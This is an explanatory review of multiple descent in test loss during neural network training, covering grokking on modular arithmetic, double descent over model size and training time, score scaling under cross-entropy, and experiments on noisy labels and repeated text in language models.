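# Multiple descent in test loss during training, and what it says about memorising and generalising solutions

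## Test loss, memorising solutions and the question at issue

Neural networks learn from a fixed set of examples, but the people who train them care mostly about how they perform on new ones. In the textbook account, error on unseen examples falls and then rises as the network starts to fit accidental features of its training set. In some training runs, the error rises and then falls again, sometimes long after the network has fitted every training example, and in a few runs this cycle repeats. Most of these cases are called either double descent over training time or delayed generalisation, also known as grokking. A popular interpretation is that the network first reaches a solution that memorises its examples, then moves to one that follows the underlying rule. This interpretation combines a claim about what the network does with a claim about where its weights go, and the two need different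 evidence.

### Training as a path

A network computes its answers from a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Before training, the researcher holds back some of the examples as a test set (many papers say "validation set") and keeps the rest as the training set. The training loss is the average penalty for wrong or hesitant answers on the training set, and the test loss is the same average on the test set. Gradient descent finds the direction in which a small change of the weights would lower the training loss fastest, and takes a step that way:

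w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is the list of weights after t steps, L is the training loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to every step. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

Each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and a training run is a path through that space. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported delayed generalisation in a small transformer, the network design behind modern language models. That transformer has about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode its input symbols. Every point in the space has a training loss and a test loss, but training uses only the training loss to adjust the weights. The test-loss curve records the test loss at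 points along the path. It is hard to interpret mostly because it gives only one number for each position, which in this transformer takes about 400,000 numbers to specify.

Many of the runs at issue also use weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero. Beren Millidge, in the essay *Grokking Grokking* (2022), writes its effect on a single weight W as

dW/dt = −η ∂L/∂W − αW

with α for the strength of the pull. Where the gradient is zero only the second term remains, and the weight shrinks exponentially. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which in the usual implementation shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. A weight that nothing opposed would halve in about 700 steps, and their runs lasted 40,000. So fitting the training set does not bring the weights to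 rest.

### Loss and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's top-scoring answer is right. Loss also depends on confidence. For a choice among K answers the network produces K scores, z(1) to z(K), and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The cross-entropy loss on one example is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the right answer y. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers therefore has a loss of ln 97, about 4.57, on every example. Test loss can go far above that figure. A network that gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7 on that example. If a network gets 90% of the test examples right with a loss near zero and has a loss of 50 on each of the others, its average loss is 5.0, so despite its high accuracy it has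 a higher loss than a network that guesses evenly.

The meaning of "fitting the training set" depends on the loss function. With squared error, the training loss can reach exactly zero, and the weight settings that reach it make up the zero-loss set. Cross-entropy loss cannot reach zero with finite weights, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly 1. Even when the correct answer has the highest score on every training example, multiplying all the scores by a constant above 1 lowers the loss further, so the gradient does not vanish. For cross-entropy, "fitted" therefore means 100% training accuracy or a training loss below some small threshold.

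### A table with blank cells

Much of the research on grokking uses one small task, which is to compute a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by a prime p. With p = 97, for example, 50 + 60 gives 13. Researchers train the network on a random part of the table of all pairs and test it on the rest. Power and colleagues encoded each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 50 and 51 are neighbours. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113 and trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. Because the table is finite, they could compute test loss on all the other pairs, with no sampling error, which is rare in machine learning.

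The task has many memorising solutions, meaning weight settings that fit the training cells but fail on the blank ones. Training on half of the mod-97 table leaves 4,705 blank cells, each with 97 possible entries. The number of ways to fill them in has more than 9,300 digits, and only one of those ways is addition. A network large enough to memorise an arbitrary table of 9,409 entries can represent any of these completions. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) mention this imbalance between memorising and generalising solutions in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* as one theory of why memorising tends to come first.

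It also has generalising solutions, and Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail the one their network learned. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p for some whole-number frequency k, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With a single frequency the margin is very small, since the runner-up scores 0.998 when p = 113. Their main network sums five frequencies, whose waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. This computation doesn't depend on which cells were in the training set, so it also fills in the blank ones. There are 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them, so the generalising solution is not a single point in weight space.

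Memorising solutions exist for any table, but generalising solutions require a pattern the network can learn. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the rows, columns and symbols of the addition table of size 97, which hides the arithmetic from a human reader but keeps the structure intact. In all 30 runs on these tables, the network memorised and then generalised, with a median test accuracy of 1.000. They also built tables of the same size from random matchings, in which each symbol still appears once per row and column but there is no underlying addition rule. In all 24 runs on these, the network fitted the training cells but ended with test accuracy below 0.0014, where chance is about 0.01. Accuracy can fall below chance because a symbol already used in a row or column is always wrong elsewhere in it. Gu and colleagues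 caution that one generalising run proves that a generalising solution exists, but does not show whether the other solutions that training could have reached would generalise too.

### Double descent as models grow

The phrase "double descent" comes from experiments that vary the size of the model rather than the length of training. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, fitted models with N random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As N grew, test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak at N = 10,000. At this point, called the interpolation threshold, the model had just enough freedom to match every training example. Beyond it, test error fell again and ended up below the bottom of the U. They attribute this to the norm, the overall size of the coefficients.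 At the threshold, an exact fit needs large, erratic coefficients. Larger models allow many exact fits, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm, which tends to be smoother. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the curve with a linear model, so it is not unique to neural networks. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) still describes its cause as an open question in the general case.

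A curve over model size cannot record movement between regions of weight space, whatever its shape. Each point on it is a different network, trained afresh, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out. Neighbouring points have weight spaces of different dimension, and no path joins them. The set of solutions also changes with size. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), no weight setting reaches zero training error until the model reaches the threshold size. A curve over training time follows one network on one training set, so the set of solutions stays the same and only the position of the weights changes.

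Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, nevertheless conjecture that the same learning dynamics underlie both axes. They trained transformers of increasing width on division mod 97 and found delayed generalisation with growing width as well as with longer training. Effective model complexity, which counts training time as part of a procedure's capacity to fit data, also suggests a connection between the axes. These are reasons to look for a common cause, but they do not identify one, and an explanation that works on the size axis needs separate support before it applies to a single run.

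### Counting descents

A descent is a stretch of training in which test loss falls. Two falls count as separate descents only if test loss rises between them by more than its ordinary fluctuations. In practice, a second descent requires test loss to climb above its lowest point so far by at least a fixed tolerance, then drop by at least that much. A run whose test loss goes 4.6, 2.0, 2.0, 0.1 has one descent, however long it stays at 2.0. A run that goes 4.6, 4.2, 15, 0.1 has two. A run that goes 4.6, 15, 0.1 has one, because the loss did not fall before it rose.

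The number of descents depends on the quantity plotted as well as the run. Davies and colleagues plot a single grokking run in three ways. Accuracy appears to stay flat and then jump, the logarithm of accuracy has a small double descent, and the loss has a much larger one. Taking a logarithm cannot create a dip, but it magnifies one near chance level that is hard to see in the ordinary plot. Loss also depends on confidence, so it can rise a long way while accuracy stays the same. Saying that a run "has three descents" therefore means little without naming the measure and the tolerance.

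### The weak form and the strong form

In its weak form, the claim about these curves is about behaviour. The network first gets only its training examples right, and later gets unseen examples right as well. Davies and colleagues describe a transition from poorly generalising to well-generalising patterns. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a change from a memorising solution to a completed generalising circuit, where a circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. For modular addition, the weak form is hardly in doubt, since test accuracy rises from near chance to near 100% while training accuracy stays at 100%.

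Test loss on its own would not establish even that much. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, gets 90% of the test examples right, and always favours its chosen answer by the same margin of score, m. Its test loss is

0.9 ln(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^m)

Suppose m grows from just above 0 to 10 and then shrinks back to 2.2, as it might if weight decay took over late in training. The test loss starts at 0.69, falls to 0.33, climbs to 1.00 and falls to 0.33 again. This is a double descent by any reasonable tolerance, even though the network's answers stay the same throughout.

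The strong form holds that the weights move from one region of solutions to another, and that the test-loss curve shows this move. Millidge's essay, which its author labels speculative, gives an early version in which a large enough network has a connected surface of weight settings with zero training loss. Training almost certainly reaches this surface at a point that generalises badly, and gradient noise then moves the weights at random until they reach a part that generalises well. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace grokking to a mismatch between the training and test landscapes. Plotted against the norm of the weights, training loss is L-shaped and test loss is U-shaped, so weights can be far too large for unseen data and still fit the training data well. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*,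 describe a transition from a memorising basin to a generalising one, where a basin is roughly a valley in the loss surface. These accounts disagree on whether anything separates the regions. Millidge argues that the surface must be connected, because a network on an isolated island of solutions would get stuck and never grok.

The strong form can also be read in a way that makes it true by definition. Test loss is a function of the weights, so if it drops while training loss stays low, the weights must have moved from a point with high test loss to one with low test loss. Describing this as a move between two "regions" adds information only if something other than test loss marks the boundary between them.

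The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* disputes the idea that a network wanders around the bottom of a memorising basin until it finds a way out. It bases its argument on Nanda and colleagues' finding that the generalising circuit grows gradually while memorisation still dominates the output. One commenter replied that every new piece of circuitry puts the network in a new basin, so it passes through dozens of them. Both sides accept the same account of training but disagree about what counts as a basin. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network to report whether the first three digits of a binary string contain an odd number of 1s. They found that most weights moved smoothly from their memorising values to their generalising ones. One could describe this as a move between basins or a gradual change within one.

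The training loss offers a firmer boundary. For a small threshold, the low-loss region is the set of all weight settings whose training loss lies below it. If the memorising and generalising settings are in separate pieces of this region, the training loss must rise above the threshold somewhere on any continuous path between them. A run with steps too small to jump the gap would then have a bump in its training loss around the time of the transition. If the training loss stays below the threshold throughout such a run, the weights have remained in one connected piece. The test-loss curve could look the same with or without the bump in training loss.

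## How test loss moves when generalisation is delayed

The best-known example of delayed generalisation is a run on division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Power and colleagues wrote each equation as a row of five symbols and scored the network only on the last one, the answer. Since y cannot be 0, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. They trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on a random half of these and tested it on the other half.

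Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. At the usual batch size of 512 examples, the network had gone through its training set about 10,000 times before its test accuracy noticeably improved.

The delay in this run is unusually long because Power and colleagues switched off weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) repeats the division task and reports about 4,000 epochs to reach 99% test accuracy, though the number varies widely with the random starting weights. The amount of training data matters even more. On another of Power and colleagues' tasks, composing permutations of five objects, the network needed at least about a quarter of the table to generalise. Near that limit, removing one percentage point of the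 data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make training five to eight times longer. With much larger training sets, the training and test curves rise almost together. With the formula x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the step budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines grokking by the delay between training and test accuracy, and warns against using the word for every late improvement. This definition leaves out the test loss, which also changes during the delay. In the division run, it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then began what Power and colleagues call a "second descent", which implies an earlier fall within the first hundred steps. This late fall does not always happen. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), Tian,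 Al-Ars and colleagues reproduced delayed generalisation on addition modulo 97, but test loss never came down when they kept a + b and b + a on the same side of the split.

### One run in three plots

The three plots by Davies and colleagues come from a repeat of this division run with a similar transformer. Test loss climbs far above 4.57, the loss from giving every answer equal probability, before it falls. Test accuracy looks flat over the same period but has a small bump, and Davies and colleagues worked out where it comes from.

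Early in training, the network learns that 0 divided by anything is 0. This rule also holds on unseen cells. The table has 96 such cells, and an even split puts about 48 of them in the test set. A network that gets all 48 right and is at chance on the other 4,608 test cells would have about 96 correct answers, or 2.1% of the test set, which is the peak Davies and colleagues report. Guessing on every cell would give 1.0%.

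Accuracy on the remaining test cells then drops below chance, as it did on the tables built from random matchings. Davies and colleagues suggest a similar cause. Each answer occurs only once per divisor, so a network that reuses answers it has memorised for that divisor is always wrong.

Power and colleagues wrote that they saw no such reversal in accuracy. Davies and colleagues reply that the bump is noticeable in the original figure, and the newsletter article *Learning After Overfitting* also describes accuracy in those experiments as rising, falling and rising again. The bump is easy to overlook on a linear axis. A rise from 1% to 2% takes up a hundredth of the height of a linear axis from 0 to 100%, but about 15% of the height of a logarithmic axis from 1% to 100%.

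The bump cannot explain the much larger rise in the loss. If 2% of the test examples went from right, with a loss near zero, to wrong, with a loss of 15, the average loss would rise by only 0.3. Most of the rise must come from examples the network was already getting wrong.

### Confidence in wrong answers

The loss on a single example splits into two parts. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, write the cross-entropy in a form equivalent to

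loss = [z(max) − z(y)] + ln Σ exp(z(k) − z(max))

Here z(max) is the highest score, or logit, and z(y) is the score of the right answer, so the bracket is the top answer's lead over the right one. The sum runs over all 97 answers and is between 1 and 97, so its logarithm is between 0 and 4.57.

If a wrong answer scores 15 higher than the right one and all the others are far behind, the loss is about 15. Doubling every score doubles that gap and raises the loss to about 30, but accuracy stays the same because the top answer does not change. Doubling the scores lowers the loss on a training set the model has fitted, but raises it on a test set where the model makes many mistakes.

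Once the network fits the training data, gradient descent therefore tends to keep enlarging the scores, which Prieto and colleagues call naive loss minimisation. In the simplest networks, which have no constant terms and use the ReLU activation (it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero), multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the scores by c to the power of the number of layers. With three layers, multiplying the weights by 1.26 doubles the scores. Prieto and colleagues measured how closely the actual updates followed this direction of scaling up all the weights in networks trained on modular arithmetic. After training accuracy reached 100%, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, rose as high as 0.9 in the output layers.

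They also tried removing this scaling with a modified optimiser that deletes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. With ordinary gradient descent plus weight decay, training loss fell while test loss rose, and later both fell. With the modified optimiser, both fell from the start, and the network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. This is good evidence that growing scores contribute to both the rise in test loss and the delay in generalisation. It doesn't show how much of the rise is due to scaling, because the modified optimiser also changes the path the weights take.

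Growing scores can even prevent the final fall in test loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves the 1 unchanged. So once the right answer's score exceeds the others by about 16, the computed loss is exactly zero and the gradient for the right answer vanishes. In some of Prieto and colleagues' runs without weight decay, test accuracy started to rise, then stopped when this happened to a large share of the examples. It rose further with 64-bit numbers. A test-loss curve that goes up and stays up may therefore reflect the number format as well as the task.

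A simpler model allows a proof that test loss can rise without limit while the classifier improves. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a linear classifier with two classes that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Under gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the weights after t steps are

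w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

The vector ŵ gives the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than ln t, if at all, so the weights settle in direction but keep growing in length. If the widest-margin boundary misclassifies even one test example, the loss on that example grows in proportion to ln t. The test loss therefore grows at the same logarithmic rate, and each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same amount to it.

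Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, although the theorem does not strictly apply in this case. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights doubled and the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the share of those images misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Soudry and colleagues advise using the classification error, not the loss, to decide when to stop training.

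Scaling cannot explain the whole rise in the division run. If all 97 scores are equal, multiplying them by any number leaves them equal, so the network must first score some wrong answers above the right one on unseen cells, presumably as a by-product of memorising the training cells. After that, scaling can account for much of the rise. At any step, multiplying all the test scores by a single positive factor leaves every prediction unchanged. As that factor approaches zero, the scores become nearly equal and the test loss approaches 4.57, so rescaling alone could remove the part of the loss above 4.57.

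Shrinking scores alone could also explain a fall in test loss from 15 to 4.57. The loss can fall well below 4.57 only if the network gives the right answers more probability than an even guess would. This further fall shows generalisation, and in the division run the rise in test accuracy to nearly 100% confirms it.

Whether a run counts as delayed generalisation can depend on whether one looks at loss or accuracy. The blog post *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy* describes a small image network trained for 100 steps on 512 pictures of blurred spots in ten positions. With little or no noise in the pictures, test loss fell clearly later than training loss, but test accuracy lagged only slightly or not at all. This is a small demonstration, and the post mentions a remaining bug in its downloadable code.

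### One descent or two

Researchers disagree about whether the loss curve in delayed generalisation is a double descent. A reader raised the question in the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), a forum post about a network that learns modular addition. Nanda replied that grokking and double descent might be related but was not convinced. In double descent over training time, Nanda said, test loss falls, rises and falls again. In grokking it starts at the value for a uniform guess and rises, which Nanda did not count as double descent.

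Davies and colleagues describe a curve with two descents, rather than Nanda's one. In their transformers of varying width, test loss falls at first, rises steeply from around the point where the network fits its training set, and then falls again. Both descriptions may be correct, since addition has no counterpart to the rule that 0 divided by anything is 0.

That rule by itself produces only a tiny first descent. Suppose a network has learned it perfectly and otherwise guesses evenly among the 96 non-zero answers. Its loss is zero on 96 of the 9,312 cells and ln 96 on the rest. The average is 4.52, about 0.06 below the starting loss of 4.57. The run would therefore have two descents with a tolerance of 0.05, but only one with a tolerance of 0.1.

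The random starting weights can add a larger fall. An untrained network rarely gives all answers the same score. If its scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, its loss starts about half a unit above 4.57, and it can lose that excess just by making its scores more equal. A curve can therefore start with a visible fall before the network has learned anything about division. Nanda's objection still applies, because in the usual picture of double descent the first fall reflects something useful the network has learned about unseen examples.

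Power and colleagues thought that grokking "might be distinct" from double descent, partly because the late fall in test loss came up to tens of thousands of epochs after the training loss had become very small. But this delay varies a lot. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained the same kind of transformer on two tasks for a million steps, without weight decay. On division modulo 96, the late fall in test error began between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, around the time the network finished fitting its training set. On permutations of five objects, it began at about 100,000 steps, after a pronounced hump. They call both curves double descent and treat grokking as another view of the same process. If changing the task can shorten the delay this much, and adding training data can shorten it further, it is hard to draw a line between the two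 phenomena.

Their other reason was that accuracy never got worse before it got better. The bump from 0/b = 0 is an exception, but it involves about 1% of the cells. In image networks trained on partly wrong labels, a dip is a main feature of the accuracy curve. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that the dip in test accuracy becomes more pronounced as the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 20%, and finds no dip with clean labels. The networks therefore differ in what they get right before the loss rises, which in the division run is almost nothing beyond one simple rule.

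Davies and colleagues accept that difference but argue for a common cause, in which a network learns some patterns faster than others and the patterns it learns more slowly generalise better. Their case depends on this mechanism, so the number of falls in a particular test loss curve can neither confirm nor refute it.

### Axes, smoothing and averages

Most published plots of delayed generalisation have a logarithmic time axis, on which each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. If the axis runs from 1 to a million, the first 100 steps of Power and colleagues' division run fill a third of the plot. The improvement in test accuracy between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000 fills a sixth, so it looks abrupt. On a linear axis, the same improvement fills 90% of the plot and looks gradual. The first 100 steps shrink to 0.01% of the width, which hides any early fall in test loss, so a reader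 could count two descents on the logarithmic plot but only one on the linear plot.

In De Mello Koch and Ghosh's division run, the gap between fitting and generalising lasts from about step 5,000 to step 100,000. They remark that a linear axis would make the gap more pronounced, but that depends on where the axis ends. If the plot stops at step 100,000, the gap fills 95% of a linear axis and about a quarter of a logarithmic one that starts at step 1. If the plot covers the full million steps, the gap fills less than 10% of the linear axis and more than 20% of the logarithmic one.

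The scale of the vertical axis also affects how prominent each change looks. Suppose test loss climbs from 4.57 to 15 and then falls to 0.001. On a linear scale, the climb stands out most, and everything below 0.1 looks like zero. On a logarithmic scale, the climb spans about half an order of magnitude and the stretch from 4.57 down to 0.001 spans more than three and a half, so the hump looks minor beside the fall. A logarithmic scale would also reveal small late movements, such as a rise from 0.001 to 0.01, which involve hardly any change in the network's answers.

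Smoothing can remove a descent from a plotted curve. Davies and colleagues smoothed their curves of accuracy and loss against network width with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. A filter three times as wide as a bell-shaped bump would cut the bump's height to about a third if applied over training time. Accuracy in the early peak on the division task would then rise only from 1.0% to about 1.3%, which is well within the noise of many plots. Saving results only every thousand steps could also miss the peak.

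Averaging test loss over several runs can produce more descents than any single run has. Suppose test loss rises once and falls once in each of two runs. Early on, the first run has a loss of 12 and the second a loss of 8, so the average is 10. The first run then generalises and its loss drops to zero while the second is still at 8, which brings the average down to 4. The second run's loss keeps rising to 14, which raises the average to 7, and the average falls again when that run generalises. The averaged curve therefore has two descents, although each run has only one. This could easily happen in practice, since networks with the same design can generalise at very different times depending on their starting weights.

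## Double descent over training time in networks trained on noisy labels

Unlike the network in the division run, image networks trained on partly wrong labels first learn to recognise most unseen images, then get worse at it, and later recover, while the training set stays the same. This is the standard case of double descent over training time.

### Wrong labels and network size

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) introduced this form of the curve in *Deep Double Descent*. They used CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs fall into ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They replaced the correct label with a random wrong one in a chosen share of the training images, usually 10% or 20%. They did this once, before training, so the network was trained on the same wrong labels in every epoch and could memorise them. They measured test error, the share of unseen images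 the network misclassifies, mostly against the correct labels.

The researchers mainly used ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, and varied its width by changing the number of filters in each layer. They trained it for 4,000 epochs. With 20% of the labels wrong, the way test error changed during training depended on the width. In the widest networks, it fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every training label, and fell again. Middle-sized networks could only just fit the labels by the end of training, and their test error fell and then rose. The smallest networks never fitted the labels, and their test error kept falling. With 10% of the labels wrong, the final error could be lower than the first minimum, so stopping at the first rise could have produced a worse network.

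The second fall appeared with three optimisers and three learning-rate schedules, but it seems to need wrong labels. None of the clean-label runs that Nakkiran and colleagues checked showed double descent over training time, although several showed a peak over model size. They regard label noise as a stand-in for difficulty. If a fixed rule too intricate for the network to learn had produced the wrong labels, an ideal classifier could predict every label, but the network would behave exactly as it does with random mistakes. The wrong labels therefore need not be random, but ordinary datasets may still not be difficult enough to produce the curve. The clean runs suggest that the two CIFAR datasets are not, at least with these training procedures.

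### Effective model complexity

To put model size and training time on one scale, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T. It is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit to within a set error ε:

EMC(T) = max { n : the average training error of T on n examples is at most ε }

The average is over random training sets of size n from the same source. T covers the whole training procedure, including the network's design, the optimiser and the number of epochs. Longer training therefore raises the EMC while the number of examples stays fixed, so the EMC can go from below that number to above it in a single run. Older measures such as Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a type of model can fit random labels, do not depend on training time and so cannot describe a peak partway through a run.

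Under the hypothesis, any change that raises the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is either sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than the number of training examples. When the two are about equal, such a change may lower or raise test error.

The third part of the hypothesis rules nothing out, and the range where it applies is undefined. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal meaning for "sufficiently" and do not fully understand what sets the width of the critical interval, so one can place almost any rise in test error inside it after the fact. They also had no principled way to choose ε and used 0.1 as a rule of thumb. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that fits every correct label and none of the wrong ones has a training error of 0.1, so by this definition it reaches the threshold before memorising any wrong labels. If 20% are wrong, it would first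 have to memorise half of them.

Their explanation for the peak fits model size better than training time. Like Belkin and colleagues, they argue that a model at the threshold size lacks a choice of exact fits, so forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels ruins its overall structure. But a wide network has many exact fits from the first step, so this cannot explain why its error rises partway through training. That requires an account of the order in which the network learns things, which is the aim of explanations based on learning speed.

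### Test error and test loss

Test loss can rise simply because a network's output scores grow, even if its predictions don't change. A rise in test error is therefore stronger evidence that generalisation has worsened. In the image networks that Nakkiran and colleagues trained, test error rose and then fell.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, reported the same shape in test loss and knew of no earlier example. They were testing a technique they call flooding, which keeps the training loss from reaching zero. If J is the ordinary training loss and b is a small positive number, the flood level, the network minimises

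|J − b| + b

When the ordinary loss J is above b, the modified loss equals J and training proceeds as usual. When J is below b, the gradient changes sign. For example, if b = 0.05 and the loss on a batch is 0.03, the modified loss is 0.07, and the next step raises the ordinary loss on that batch. The training loss then stays near b for the rest of the run. On standard image datasets with no added label noise, test loss in most set-ups fell, rose and fell again, sometimes within about 100 epochs.

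Flooding limits confidence. An average cross-entropy of 0.05 corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for the right answer, so the scores cannot keep growing as they do in ordinary training. The second fall in loss may therefore come largely from better-judged confidence. For one network on CIFAR-10, trained without altered copies of the images, final accuracy was 75.3% with flooding and 75.4% without it. With altered copies and a falling learning rate, flooding raised accuracy from 88.1% to 89.6%, so some answers improved too. Ishida and colleagues suggest that the weights drift at random during flooding until they reach a flatter part of the loss surface. They found that the test loss was flatter at the end of training than when the training loss first dropped below b, but they checked this along only one direction through weight space.

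### Smoothness around the training images

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) examined how a network fits its training points as test error rises and falls. A curve through noisy points can stay close to the true trend except for a narrow spike at each wrong point. If large networks fitted their data this way, a wrong label would do little harm to predictions for other images.

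The researchers trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels for 4,000 epochs, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. For each training image, they held the weights fixed and measured how fast the loss changes with small changes to the image, using the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. They also estimated the curvature, which is how fast that gradient changes. To measure further from each image, they made a series of slightly degraded copies and averaged both measures along the path through them.

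Networks of width 15 or more could fit the whole training set. In networks wider than 15, slope and curvature rose and later fell during training, much as test error did. As width increased, both measures peaked at 15 and then dropped quickly. The widest networks had no spikes. They confidently predicted the wrong label over a whole neighbourhood of each mislabelled image, and also fitted the correctly labelled images smoothly. Gamba and colleagues conclude that the network loses accuracy near mislabelled images and gains it near correctly labelled ones, which are four times as numerous.

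Two of their control experiments show that a smoother fit does not by itself make predictions accurate. In one, they gave wrong labels to 80% of the training images in 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. As width grew, test error showed a double descent for the untouched classes but not for the corrupted ones, although the fit became smooth around both. In the other, every training label was wrong. The fit still became smoother past the threshold, but accuracy stayed near chance throughout. Both controls vary width rather than training time, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens during a single run. The measurements also describe how the loss depends on the image with the weights held fixed, so they cannot show whether the weights moved from one region to another.

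### Following right and wrong labels separately

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained three plain, fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers. They trained the largest for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million. At logarithmically spaced points in training, they computed the loss separately for the correctly and the wrongly labelled images. For the wrongly labelled images, they computed it against both the wrong label and the true one.

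In the largest network, training went through three phases. Up to about epoch 100, the network learned only the correctly labelled images. From then until about epoch 7,000, it learned the wrong labels and its test loss rose. After that, test loss fell until the end of the run, while the network fitted the wrong labels slightly better than before. The final network reproduces the wrong training labels and also does well on unseen images, a combination known as benign overfitting. This run therefore doesn't fit the simple picture of a network leaving a memorising solution for a generalising one.

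The two smaller networks fitted right and wrong labels about as well as the largest, but neither had a second fall in test loss, so fitting every label is evidently not enough to cause one. Test loss never rose noticeably in the network with four hidden layers, while in the smallest it rose and stayed up. Kubo and colleagues describe this as consistent with the three size classes of Nakkiran and colleagues, but the match is poor. In the earlier work, the middle-sized networks had the U-shaped curve and the smallest kept improving, whereas here the smallest got worse even though it fitted its data.

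They also examined whether the network separated the two kinds of image internally. For each class, such as frogs, they averaged the activity of each hidden layer over the correctly labelled frogs and over the mislabelled ones, then computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. The similarity fell during training, most strongly in the layers nearest the output. It began to fall at about epoch 1,000 in the two larger networks and about epoch 30,000 in the smallest, in each case when the loss on the wrong labels started to drop steeply. Unseen images that the network classified correctly produced activity like that of the correctly labelled training images, while the activity for misclassified ones was more like that for the mislabelled images.

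Some of this follows almost directly from the set-up. A network trained to classify one frog as a frog and another as a lorry has to process them differently somewhere before the output, and a test frog that it classifies as a lorry will probably resemble the mislabelled one. The separation alone also cannot explain the second fall, because it began thousands of epochs earlier and went about as far in the network with four hidden layers, where no second fall occurred.

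Another change came closer in time to the second fall in test loss. In the second hidden layer of the largest network, one neuron out of 2,048 reached more than ten times the root-mean-square activity of the rest. It began to stand out at about epoch 7,000, when the fall started. Its activity depended on what the image showed, not on the label the network had been given. Kubo and colleagues propose that the neuron helps compress the main patterns into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to store the wrong labels. But similar neurons appeared in both smaller networks shortly before the millionth epoch, without a second fall in test loss. Switching the neuron off at different points in training would test the proposal more directly than the match in timing does.

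### Language models that see the same text again

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually train them on most of their text only once. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained each model on 100 billion tokens, a fixed share of which came from a small set of text repeated many times. They measured test loss on separate text that contained none of the repeated material.

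When 90% of the tokens were repeats, several models with 800 million weights showed double descent, with test loss falling, rising in the middle of training and falling again. This happened when the small set of repeated text appeared between about 100 and 10,000 times. With 50% repeats, the rise flattened into a long plateau. Hernandez and colleagues regard the plateau as the same phenomenon, although it leaves only one descent. Both the rise and the plateau occurred as the training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

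Test loss could fall the second time here simply because the model has finished memorising the repeated text and goes on learning from the new text. Even with 90% repeats, it reads 10 billion tokens of new text over the run. This explanation does not apply to the image networks.

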